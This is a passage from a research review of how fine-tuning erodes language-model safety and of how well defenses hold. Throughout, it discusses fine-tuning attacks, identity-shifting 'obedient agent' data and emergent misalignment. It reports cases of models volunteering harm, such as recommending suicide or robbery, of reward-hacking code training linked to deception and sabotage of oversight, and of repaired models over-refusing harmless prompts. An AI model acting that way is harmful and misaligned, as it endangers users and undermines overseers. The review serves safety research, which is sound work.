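Most studies use ability tests to check whether retrained models refuse too much. Guo and colleagues retrained models that had been fine-tuned on 5,000 benign examples. Most scores stayed about the same or rose slightly, but one fully fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Zhang, He and colleagues found almost no change in math, database queries or chat summaries after retraining on a single refusal example. These results show that the models don't refuse everything, but a model that refuses any request with an alarming word in it could still pass such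 tests, because a math problem seldom sounds dangerous. XSTest would be a better check because it includes safe prompts worded like dangerous ones. A retrained model should refuse those prompts at the same rate as the original model.

In *Safety at One Shot*, adding more safety examples improved safety little further and noticeably reduced performance on the new task. The paper also tests adding the main directions of the refusal's gradient straight to the weights. Harmful compliance dropped sharply once the strength of this correction passed 0.8, but above 1.2 the model began to reject harmless requests. The correction therefore worked without this side effect only in a narrow range of strengths.

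One of the repairs paired the request "Tell me something bad" with a reply that the model did not understand the question, rather than a proper refusal. Training on this pair reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from 95.5% to 0%, as low as with a real refusal. But a judge that checks only for harmful content would give a perfect score to a model that has learned to say it doesn't understand. Showing that safety training has returned would require checking whether the model gives reasons that fit the request, and whether it also claims not to understand other requests.

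### A second round of fine-tuning

Another test is to repeat the damaging fine-tuning on the repaired model. If the repair restored the original safety training, the model should resist about as well as it did the first time. If it fails sooner, the repair probably added new refusals that are easier to remove.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* alternated attacks and repairs on Llama-3.1-8B for five rounds. With each round, the model was somewhat less unsafe after the attack and somewhat less safe after the repair, and its general ability declined modestly. The training runs therefore didn't simply cancel the ones before them. However, all the attacks used harmful data, and the repairs used the large preference datasets.

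Huang and colleagues found that benign training quickly reversed broad misalignment in their models, but a few more steps on the bad data brought it back. OpenAI's repairs may have the same weakness, since a model that can be re-aligned with 120 examples may have lost and regained its good behavior only on the surface.

Huang and colleagues earlier found that models lose uniform refusals faster than varied ones. A repair that uses only one refusal has the most uniform data possible. If that finding carries over, the repaired model should lose its refusals sooner than the original when its owner next fine-tunes it on ordinary instructions, whether benign or harmful data did the first damage.

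## Does adversarial fine-tuning change the model's character as well as its refusals?

A harmful compliance rate measures only how often a model complies with dangerous requests, but some training data also change how it answers ordinary questions. One version of GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to get money, it included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting in its list. A model that had only lost its refusals might explain how to rob a bank if asked, but there is no particular reason to expect it to suggest robbery in answer to an ordinary question.

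Volunteering harm in this way is a sign of broad misalignment, known in the literature as emergent misalignment. The example comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who also found that a little retraining mostly reverses the effect. They count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Their 44 test questions include open-ended remarks such as "hey I feel bored".

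For training data, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. It gave each request a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage on average.

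The bad-advice data pair innocent requests with answers that could hurt the person who asked. The two usual kinds of adversarial fine-tuning data are different, because the requests in explicit harmful data are not innocent and the answers in identity-shifting data would not hurt the person who asked. Results about bad advice may therefore not carry over to either kind.

### Finding the features that changed

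To see what the wrong answers had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that breaks a hidden state h into parts that people can try to interpret:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and zᵢ is how active that feature is at the current token. The offset b is the same for every token. Training adjusts the directions to bring the sum as close to h as possible while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. The OpenAI autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which only 64 could be active at once. Because so few can be active, a feature often has a recognizable role, such as responding to recipes or French text.

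The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text. Its features therefore describe distinctions the model had learned before it became a chat assistant. They then ran the original and fine-tuned chat models on the 44 questions and calculated how much each feature's average activity increased after fine-tuning.

An increase alone does not show that a feature affects behavior. Wang and colleagues therefore steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction with these features reduced their misalignment.

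The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime pilots joking about firing on houses. Steering the model with it produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, and one is most active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

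Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic one because that character helps the model predict the advice. This also brings out the character's other behavior. Some informal support comes from reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers, whose written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy persona" or being "AntiGPT".

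### What the toxic persona feature detects

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the bad-advice and insecure-code datasets and their correct counterparts. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers had ranked the features partly by how much they increased in nine of the misaligned models, and with 2.1 million candidates, some feature was almost bound to separate those nine. But the feature also separated the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which the researchers hadn't used in the ranking.

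A stronger test used datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the health advice was wrong or when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples (300) were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

This makes the feature a possible early warning and shows that it can rise without any misaligned answers to the 44 questions. In some cases, the questions probably miss bad behavior. GPT-4o scored 0% on misalignment after training on programming answers that cheated their automatic tests, but the feature had risen, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. This suggests that the feature responds to a wider range of bad behavior than the misalignment score covers.

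### A model that never learned to refuse

If losing refusals were enough to make a model broadly misaligned, a model that had never learned to refuse should already be broadly misaligned. OpenAI had such a model, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o used for internal evaluations. OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the model's training data, then rewarded it for answering every query.

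Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of this model's answers to the 44 questions were misaligned, concentrated in a few areas. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to someone who asked an innocent question about handling a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions. The model's answers did not generally show malicious intent across the questions, so a model can lack refusals without being broadly misaligned.

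Nobody had asked for the answers that make up the 7%. Wang and colleagues think they are probably a side effect of training the model to comply with everything, including requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. Explicit harmful fine-tuning trains much the same compliance, so it could also lead the model to produce a small amount of harmful content that nobody requested, in areas close to its training examples.

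Supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers made this model about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained one. When reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, however, the helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers.

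### Mild misalignment from benign data

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the safety-trained GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, much of it harmless. Some of these models gave misaligned answers after only five to ten training steps. One model, trained on ordinary Python functions, advised a user to urinate on the lawn every morning to keep a neighbor off it.

The misalignment probably came from the unfamiliar writing style of the human answers rather than from bad advice or a malicious character. The misaligned answers came from models that were also becoming incoherent, and among checkpoints that passed a coherence threshold, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on bad answers did only slightly and inconsistently more damage than training on good ones, and the toxic persona feature was barely active after either. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human answers, often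 almost imperceptibly, the models trained on them were more coherent and less misaligned.

In the helpful-only model, by contrast, benign human data raised misalignment to as much as three times the original level, while the answers stayed coherent. Most of the bad answers were of the same few types as before, so benign training in this case strengthened an existing fault without spreading it to new areas. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be linked to the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found after benign fine-tuning, but did not investigate the link.

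### Erosion or a new character?

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes alignment and lets the base model's behavior return. On this account, fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment without strengthening a particular character. The proposal resembles the idea that benign fine-tuning moves a model back toward its state before safety training.

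Giordani compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. In one example, the base and insecure-code models assigned similar probabilities to an answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill people who threaten it. Both probabilities were much higher than the chat model's. Giordani reports the same pattern on larger datasets.

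To compare internal states, Giordani defined an alignment direction at each layer,

v = average state of the chat model − average state of the base model,

using the first 64 tokens of insecure-code answers. In the early layers, the insecure-code model's position along this direction was close to the chat model's. In deeper layers, it moved toward the base model's.

However, the direction is a rather poor measure of alignment, because it includes everything that chat training changed, such as tone and formatting. It also comes from the same kind of text that the third model had just learned to write, so a shift on that text could reflect only the change in how the model writes code. Giordani partly addresses this by showing that chat training changed the model's response to insecure code and to toxic conversation along similar directions. But that comparison uses only the base and chat models,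 so it does not show that insecure-code training reversed the shared change.

Another experiment used two datasets with identical insecure code in the answers. In one, the requests included an explanation that the code was for teaching or security research. Earlier work had found that only the version without this explanation causes broad misalignment. Giordani calculated the training gradients for examples from both datasets and subtracted the mean. The resulting gradients for examples from different datasets often pointed in opposite directions.

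Subtracting a mean can create that opposition. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. If Giordani averaged over both datasets together, the result shows that the model distinguishes between the two kinds of request, but not that training on them would change it in opposite directions overall.

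In both the erosion and persona accounts, the malicious behavior originates in pretraining, which is where Wang and colleagues' persona features come from. The accounts differ on what the fine-tuning data must contain. If eroding chat training is enough, ordinary data that erode it should also produce malicious behavior. On the persona account, fine-tuning has to strengthen a malicious character, so the data must make such a character more likely.

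The helpful-only model became broadly misaligned even though it had no trained refusals to lose, which is evidence against the simplest erosion account. But it did have other chat training, and losing that could have contributed to the misalignment. The teaching examples are harder to explain as simple erosion, because the model learned to write the same insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. Giordani interprets them as showing that the model learns the intent behind the data, which makes the erosion account quite similar to the persona account.

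### Weights that harmful answers share

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the individual weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse. For each weight W, they calculated

I = W · ∂L/∂W,

where L is the loss on harmful answers. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I. If I is −0.1, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes those answers less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary Alpaca answers.

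The researchers needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. To test Llama-3.1-8B, they disabled its refusals and wrote the opening words of its answers to harmful requests. Removing the weights lowered its harmfulness score under this attack from 0.67 to 0.35 out of 1. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused too often.

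Weights that supported one type of harmful answer also supported others. For example, removing the weights behind answers about malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Changing only five to seven neighboring layers was enough to disable refusals, while harmful answers depended on weights spread over far more of the network.

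If benign and adversarial fine-tuning both disable refusals, both models may write harmful answers with the same weights, so similar answers would be weak evidence that their refusals had failed in the same way. But explicit harmful data can do more than disable refusals. Training on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in the models that had lost these weights, though many of the new answers had the right format but little usable content.

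Orgad and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on broad misalignment. They identified the weights that supported bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, and removed them before fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but removing the weights reduced how broadly misaligned they became. Removing weights identified with one dataset often helped with another.

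Removing the harmful-answer weights reduced broad misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. The researchers conclude that compliance with harmful requests and broad misalignment are distinct problems. If they are right, the shared weights for harmful answers are not evidence that a single malicious character is behind both.

### Dependence on the data and the training method

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that broadly misaligned models do not all use the same internal direction. The persona account would be simplest if they did. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models and compared the directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

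They also removed these directions from the version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own direction lowered its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised the share to 15.3%. A direction that increases misalignment in one model can evidently reduce it in another.

The format of the data accounts for part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. In a Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of 0.46. Orgad and colleagues' three datasets were all advice, so the weights they found may be shared mainly within that format.

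Li and colleagues could also predict which questions would draw malicious answers. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal states. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness of −0.73. The average was −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code and tested on a larger set of prompts. It was only −0.08 for the original models when they were instructed to be evil.

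They argue from this that broad misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. The argument counts against an all-or-nothing switch, but a character could also be more active on some prompts than on others. The correlations also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the two conditions were almost indistinguishable on this measure.

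Even with identical data, the result can depend on which weights are trained. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, the model used a persona direction, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. With full fine-tuning, it did not use that direction, and 0.3% were misaligned. They explain the difference by describing the persona as a shortcut for learning the task, which is less necessary when all the weights can change.

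Some of their other results suggest that the direction helps cause misalignment. Adding it to a related model that shared only pretraining with the original made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model misaligned by training on a more openly harmful dataset, removing the direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

But steering Qwen2.5-32B away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%, and doing the same to the 7-billion-parameter version raised it from about 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions caused no such increase. The model can apparently learn to be misaligned without using this direction, so low activation in a persona feature does not prove that a model's character is unchanged.

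### Refusals, abilities and misalignment measured separately

A malicious answer, a mistake and a willingness to help with a crime can all raise a single misalignment score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues built a benchmark that measures them separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA on each of thirteen datasets, which included wrong advice, insecure code, false facts and malicious answers. They tested each fine-tuned model for eight kinds of bad behavior on 3,202 prompts, leaving out prompts on the subject of its training data.

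For each behavior, the benchmark reports

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, because the behavior has increased by half of the maximum possible amount. The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets. "Dangerous requests" measures harmful answers to AdvBench-style requests, and "anti-human" covers questions about topics such as human oversight and AI power. The last three columns give changes in percentage points.

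| Model | Overall shift | Dangerous requests | Anti-human | Refusals | Abilities | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.462 | −6.3 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.354 | −4.1 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.235 | −2.8 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.241 | +2.5 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.254 | +3.8 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
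| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.244 | −1.6 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.066 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Gemma-3-12B was nearly the reverse of the helpful-only GPT-4o, which lacked refusals but had little broad misalignment. After fine-tuning, Gemma refused slightly more often and kept its abilities, yet it gave anti-human answers to about 24% of the relevant questions, up from almost none. The rate at which it gave harmful answers to dangerous requests rose by only eight percentage points. Broad misalignment can therefore develop while most refusals stay in place.

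In Ministral-3-14B, both kinds of behavior became much worse. The rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose by 58 points, while the refusal rate fell by only six. The refusal rate is a poor substitute for the harmful compliance rate because it covers all prompts, including many that no model would have reason to refuse, and because a model can also avoid harm by giving a safe answer.

Lost ability explains little of the overall pattern, although it may have inflated Ministral's score. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be due to its unusual architecture, in which LoRA left unchanged many of the components that combine information across tokens. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

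For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a benign control on the same prompts with good answers. The control for the thirteenth, insecure code, was looser because it used secure code with mostly different prompts. The average overall shift was −0.023 after benign training and 0.233 after misaligned training. For anti-human answers, the figures were 0.002 and 0.232. Abilities rose by 0.14 points in the benign runs and fell by 1.36 in the misaligned ones. Fine-tuning on these subjects with good answers had almost no effect, so the content of the answers must have caused most of the misalignment.

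Ministral had an overall shift of 0.275 after benign training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Some of Ministral's misalignment after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code in general.

The controls are weaker evidence against the erosion account than they seem. Their average shift on dangerous requests was −0.016, so this benign training had not weakened the models' safety, although fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly often does. Running the anti-human questions on benign fine-tunes that have lost many of their refusals would show whether that loss also changes their character.

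### Which training data do persona features mark?

The evidence linking persona features to misalignment comes mostly from data in which the assistant misleads or endangers someone who asked an innocent question. Such answers suggest a malicious or careless speaker. An answer to a harmful request can also come from a helpful assistant with no limits, so it is weaker evidence that the speaker would give harmful answers unprompted. The helpful-only model's low score and the separate sets of weights that Orgad and colleagues found both fit this distinction.

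Identity-shifting data teach the model an obedient character. An "Absolutely Obedient Agent" would presumably help with a fraud if the user asked. But the message "hey I feel bored" contains no harmful instruction, so the agent could respond by suggesting a walk. If the model learns the role as written, it should comply with harmful requests much more often, while its answers to ordinary questions stay harmless.

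The toxic persona feature might rise after this training even if the model has not become malicious. Wang and colleagues found that the feature is strongly active on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a character, such as a career counselor who ignores ethics and law, and the AOA prompt has a similar form. In that case, a rise would show that the model associates unconditional obedience with disreputable characters. We could tell whether it had become malicious only from its answers to ordinary questions.

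Persona features are therefore better understood as markers of some kinds of harmful training data than of adversarial data in general. They respond strongly to bad advice and barely to the benign human-written data that OpenAI tested. The case for a shift toward a malicious character is much weaker for explicitly harmful and identity-shifting data, the two kinds that most comparisons with benign fine-tuning use. A low persona-feature reading would not rule out such a shift, because Drake and Eberstadt's models could become misaligned without using the persona direction.

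## Do defenses against harmful fine-tuning also stop benign erosion?

Defenses offer a more direct test than persona features of whether benign and adversarial data weaken refusals in the same way. Each defense restricts a particular change to the model. If that restriction prevents the damage from one kind of data but not the other, the two kinds may weaken refusals through different changes.

### What a defense can reveal

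A defense that works against both benign and adversarial fine-tuning may simply make the model change less in general, as LoRA and sharpness-aware training may also do. Its success would then not show that the two kinds of damage share a mechanism. In the extreme case, a learning rate of zero would prevent both completely without showing how either one works. To rule out this explanation, researchers can apply an equally strong restriction to some other part of the model and check that the defended model still learns its new task.

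Other defenses work on benign data and fail on harmful data. Two explanations are simpler than a difference in mechanism. The harmful run may have made larger updates to the model. Harmful examples, unlike math problems, also reward compliance with harmful requests at every step, so if a defense blocks one change that produces compliance, training continues until another change does. Benign and harmful runs could therefore do the same damage by the same mechanism without a defense, yet respond differently when one is added.

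A defense that protected against harmful data but not benign data would be more informative. Harmful data usually do more damage, so a stronger effect on safety could not explain why the defense failed on benign data.

### Hardening a model before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how others fine-tune them. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed an early defense for this situation. Before release, the developer trains the model to minimize

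L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful.

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. L_noise measures how far the internal states for harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it should remove information from those states. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers. It is subtracted, so training makes these answers less likely. The method targets the model's ability to produce harmful answers more than its tendency to refuse.

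The defense worked well against the kind of data it was built for. Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model's average harmfulness, scored by a classifier from 0 to 1, rose from 0.05 to 0.74 without the defense but only to 0.12 with it. Training the model on 10,000 additional refusals before the attack gave no protection, and the score still rose to 0.76. Guo and colleagues' extra safety training also did little against benign Alpaca data, so adding more ordinary refusals seems to fail against both harmful and benign fine-tuning.

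The defense did much less against the other data from the 2023 experiments. On the GPT-4 judge's five-point scale, identity-shifting data raised the undefended model's harmfulness from 1.02 to 4.2 and the defended model's from 1.03 to 3.4. Alpaca raised the defended model's score by more (0.97 points, from 1.16 to 2.13) than the undefended model's (0.66 points, from 1.02 to 1.68). This contradicts Rosati and colleagues' claim that their method defends against both datasets.

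This is the informative pattern, in which a defense works against harmful data but not benign data. However, the choice of test requests could also explain the result. The defense was apparently trained on BeaverTails, while the judge scored answers to 330 requests that Qi and colleagues wrote. In a separate experiment, the BeaverTails version of the defense failed completely when the attack used 100 of those requests with harmful answers, and the classifier score reached 0.74. Adding the other 230 requests to the defense's training data cut the score to 0.01. The defense may therefore have left the model able to answer requests like these, so that fine-tuning on Alpaca only had to weaken its refusals. Testing the Alpaca-trained model on BeaverTails questions would separate the two explanations. The defense's strength also varies with the random seed. It withstood three epochs of a strong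 attack with one seed but failed after one epoch with another.

Another experiment in the paper is more informative about what benign and harmful training have in common. Rosati and colleagues trained both models on five harmless datasets for turning ordinary text into structured data, and neither model became more harmful. They then attacked the models with 1,000 BeaverTails examples. The undefended model's score rose to between 0.55 and 0.75, compared with 0.47 when it was attacked without the harmless training. The defended model's score reached 0.27 after one of the datasets and at most 0.08 after the others.

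Harmless training can leave a model's answers to harmful requests unchanged and still make a later attack more effective. I would expect this if both kinds of data weakened the same safeguard, but the harmless data didn't weaken it enough to change those answers. However, the harmless runs also taught the model to begin its answers without the usual chat phrases, and that alone might have made the attack more effective.

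### Protecting the first few tokens

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can change the training objective. In their work on shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues designed an objective that resists changes to the opening of an answer. It multiplies the ordinary gradient for token t by a weight that can be written as

w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t),

where r_t is the probability that the model now gives the target token, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. At the start of training, r_t is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the target token becomes more likely than it was originally, the weight shrinks. The constant β_t sets how fast this happens. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

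Suppose a target token has become ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model. The weight is then 0.48 if it is the first token of the answer, 0.02 if it is the third, and 0.89 if it is the fiftieth. The model has almost stopped learning the third token but keeps learning the fiftieth nearly as before.

This defense worked about equally well on all the data that had substantially damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, preventing between 88% and 96% of the increase in harmful compliance in each case. With the defense, harmful compliance was 4.6% instead of 88.9% after explicit harmful training, and 8.1% instead of 79.5% after identity-shifting training. It was 3.2% instead of 23.4% after training on chat summaries (Samsum), and 3.2% instead of 15.4% after training on database queries. A chat version of Gemma 7B showed similar protection against both attacks, but ordinary benign training had barely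 harmed that model, so there was little harm for the defense to prevent.

The models still learned their new tasks with the defense in place, although Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K math problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without it. The defense worked about equally well against benign and adversarial data, which suggests that both depend on changing the opening of the answer to erode safety.

The result for the adversarial data is a little surprising, because Leong and colleagues, and later Tian and colleagues, found that models trained on harmful examples often began a refusal and then helped anyway. Qi and colleagues' objective left the later tokens of harmful answers almost free to change, yet few harmful answers followed. Apparently, training on those later tokens is not enough to make a model abandon its refusals if the opening is protected. The result is also hard to reconcile with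 Li, Liu and colleagues' finding that excluding the first five tokens from training improved safety only slightly. The two studies used different data and models, so testing both methods in one experiment would help.

### Keeping refusal states in place

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect internal states instead of output tokens. Their method freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit its hidden states at chosen layers. Beforehand, it identifies a refusal subspace in the aligned model, which is a small set of directions associated with refusing. The training objective is

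L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²,

where h is a hidden state before the edit, h′ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the refusal subspace. If refusal had a single direction and an edit moved the state 3 units along it and 4 units at right angles to it, the penalty would be 9λ. The 4 units would cost nothing, so the model could use them to learn its task.

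The table shows harmful compliance on AdvBench for Llama-3.1-8B after each kind of training.

| Training data | LoRA | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicit harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K (math) | 36.0% | 3.5% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 35.0% | 4.0% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0% | 4.8% |

RefusalGuard worked on both kinds of data, and somewhat better on the harmful examples. It cut the rate to about a tenth of the undefended rate after benign training and about a hundredth after harmful training. Run length may explain the difference, because training on a full dataset normally takes many more steps than training on ten examples, which gives the states more time to drift.

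Comparing RefusalGuard with LoRA overstates the effect of the penalty, because only LoRA changes the weights. Asif and Amiri also varied the penalty's strength, λ, while keeping the rest of the method the same. Harmful compliance fell from 41% with no penalty to 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5, so the penalty clearly accounts for much of RefusalGuard's protection. The usefulness score fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and 0.749.

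Poppi and Lukas blocked the reversion direction only during harmless training. The RefusalGuard results come close to the missing experiment with harmful training. If restricting movement in one small subspace prevents most of the damage from both kinds of data, both probably move the model's states within it. But the experiment needs a control that penalizes movement in a random subspace of the same size. It is also unclear why the model complied with 7% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning in the tests that varied λ, but with only 0.9% to 2.0% on three benchmarks after harmful training with RefusalGuard. Either the tests differed or the method made the model refuse more than it originally did.

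In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the weights. They penalize every part of the weight change that does not lie along the alignment direction, which is the difference between the aligned and unaligned models. When 20% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, the penalty reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 46.8% to 6.0%. With clean data, the share was only 2.4% without the defense and 1.6% with it, so the experiment hardly tests benign erosion.

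A penalty on the part of an update outside the alignment direction may not test the role of direction very well either. Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates were almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. The penalty therefore falls on practically the whole update and works much like a penalty on its size.

Lee and colleagues measured how far shrinking a fine-tuning update can restore refusals by itself. They took the weight updates from harmful fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B and projected them onto directions derived from the difference between the aligned and base models. This left only a small part of each update and restored refusals to 80–96% of requests. Shrinking the original updates to the same size, without changing their direction, restored refusals to 28–78%. The choice of direction mattered, but shrinking alone accounted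 for a good part of the repair. Against attacks designed to evade such repairs, shrinking worked as well as projecting.

### Treating the loss of safety as forgetting

Continual learning studies how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat safety as the old task and test whether continual-learning methods preserve it. They gave the base version of Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on math, movie-review sentiment or programming. Some runs used clean data, and in others they replaced a share of the data with harmful examples from BeaverTails. Clean math data did so much damage in this study that the math runs allow an unusually close comparison of the two conditions. The table gives harmful compliance for the math runs, averaged over three benchmarks.

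| Method | Clean | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Average Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 16.6% | not run | not run |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | 44.8% | not run | not run | not run |

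DER stores a few hundred safety examples with the aligned model's logits for them. During fine-tuning, it penalizes the squared difference between the model's current logits and the stored ones. It was the most reliable method, but this does not show that forgetting caused the damage, because DER in effect repairs the model while fine-tuning damages it, and *Safety at One Shot* found that a single refusal could repair damage from every kind of data. DER also made the model more cautious. With 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

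EWC uses no safety examples during fine-tuning. It estimates how much each weight matters to safety and penalizes changes to weight i by

(λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²,

where F_i is that weight's own entry in the Fisher matrix and θ_i,safe is its value in the aligned model. This is close to a direct test of the idea that benign training overwrites a few weights on which refusals depend. On math, EWC still left harmful compliance at 44.8%. On programming it reduced the rate from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model's score on the programming test fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. The failure counts against the simplest version of the idea. It counts less against Springer and colleagues' theory, because their sensitive directions combine many weights and EWC considers each weight separately.

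LwF keeps the model's last hidden states close to those of the aligned model on the user's own data. Its protection collapses suddenly between 10% and 20% harmful data, so it would appear to stop both kinds of damage if tested only at 10%, but only the benign kind if tested only at 20%. The 10% figures need checking because they are identical to the clean ones on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), which may be a copying error.

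A-GEM gives the clearest difference between clean and harmful data. It also stores safety examples, but uses them only to correct the direction of each update. Let g be the gradient on the user's data and g_safe the gradient on the stored safety examples. If their inner product is negative, a step that helps the new task would raise the loss on the safety examples, and A-GEM replaces g with

g − (⟨g, g_safe⟩ / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe.

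With g = (2, −3) and g_safe = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0), so the update drops the component that opposes safety and keeps the neutral one.

On math data, A-GEM cut harmful compliance from 66.0% to 0.9% when the data was clean, but only from 76.7% to 16.6% when 10% of it was harmful, although the undefended rates were fairly close. On programming data, the rates with A-GEM were 0.4% for clean data and 6.8% with harmful data mixed in. Alssum and colleagues explain that this kind of projection works poorly when two tasks have contradictory goals. Math training conflicts with safety only incidentally, so the model can still learn the math after the conflicting part of the update is removed, whereas harmful examples train the very behavior that safety training opposes. The correction also protects only the average loss on the stored examples, and only for small steps, so repeated harmful examples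 can still train the model to answer requests that the stored examples do not represent.

### Freezing the layers that matter

If refusals depend on certain layers, a provider could freeze those layers during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. This range includes the layer where patching in the aligned model's states had restored refusals. They then fine-tuned the remaining layers on 100 examples of a legitimate task, some replaced with harmful ones. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the model refused. The original model refused 92% to 96%.

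| Harmful share of the 100 examples | No layers frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Same number of top layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
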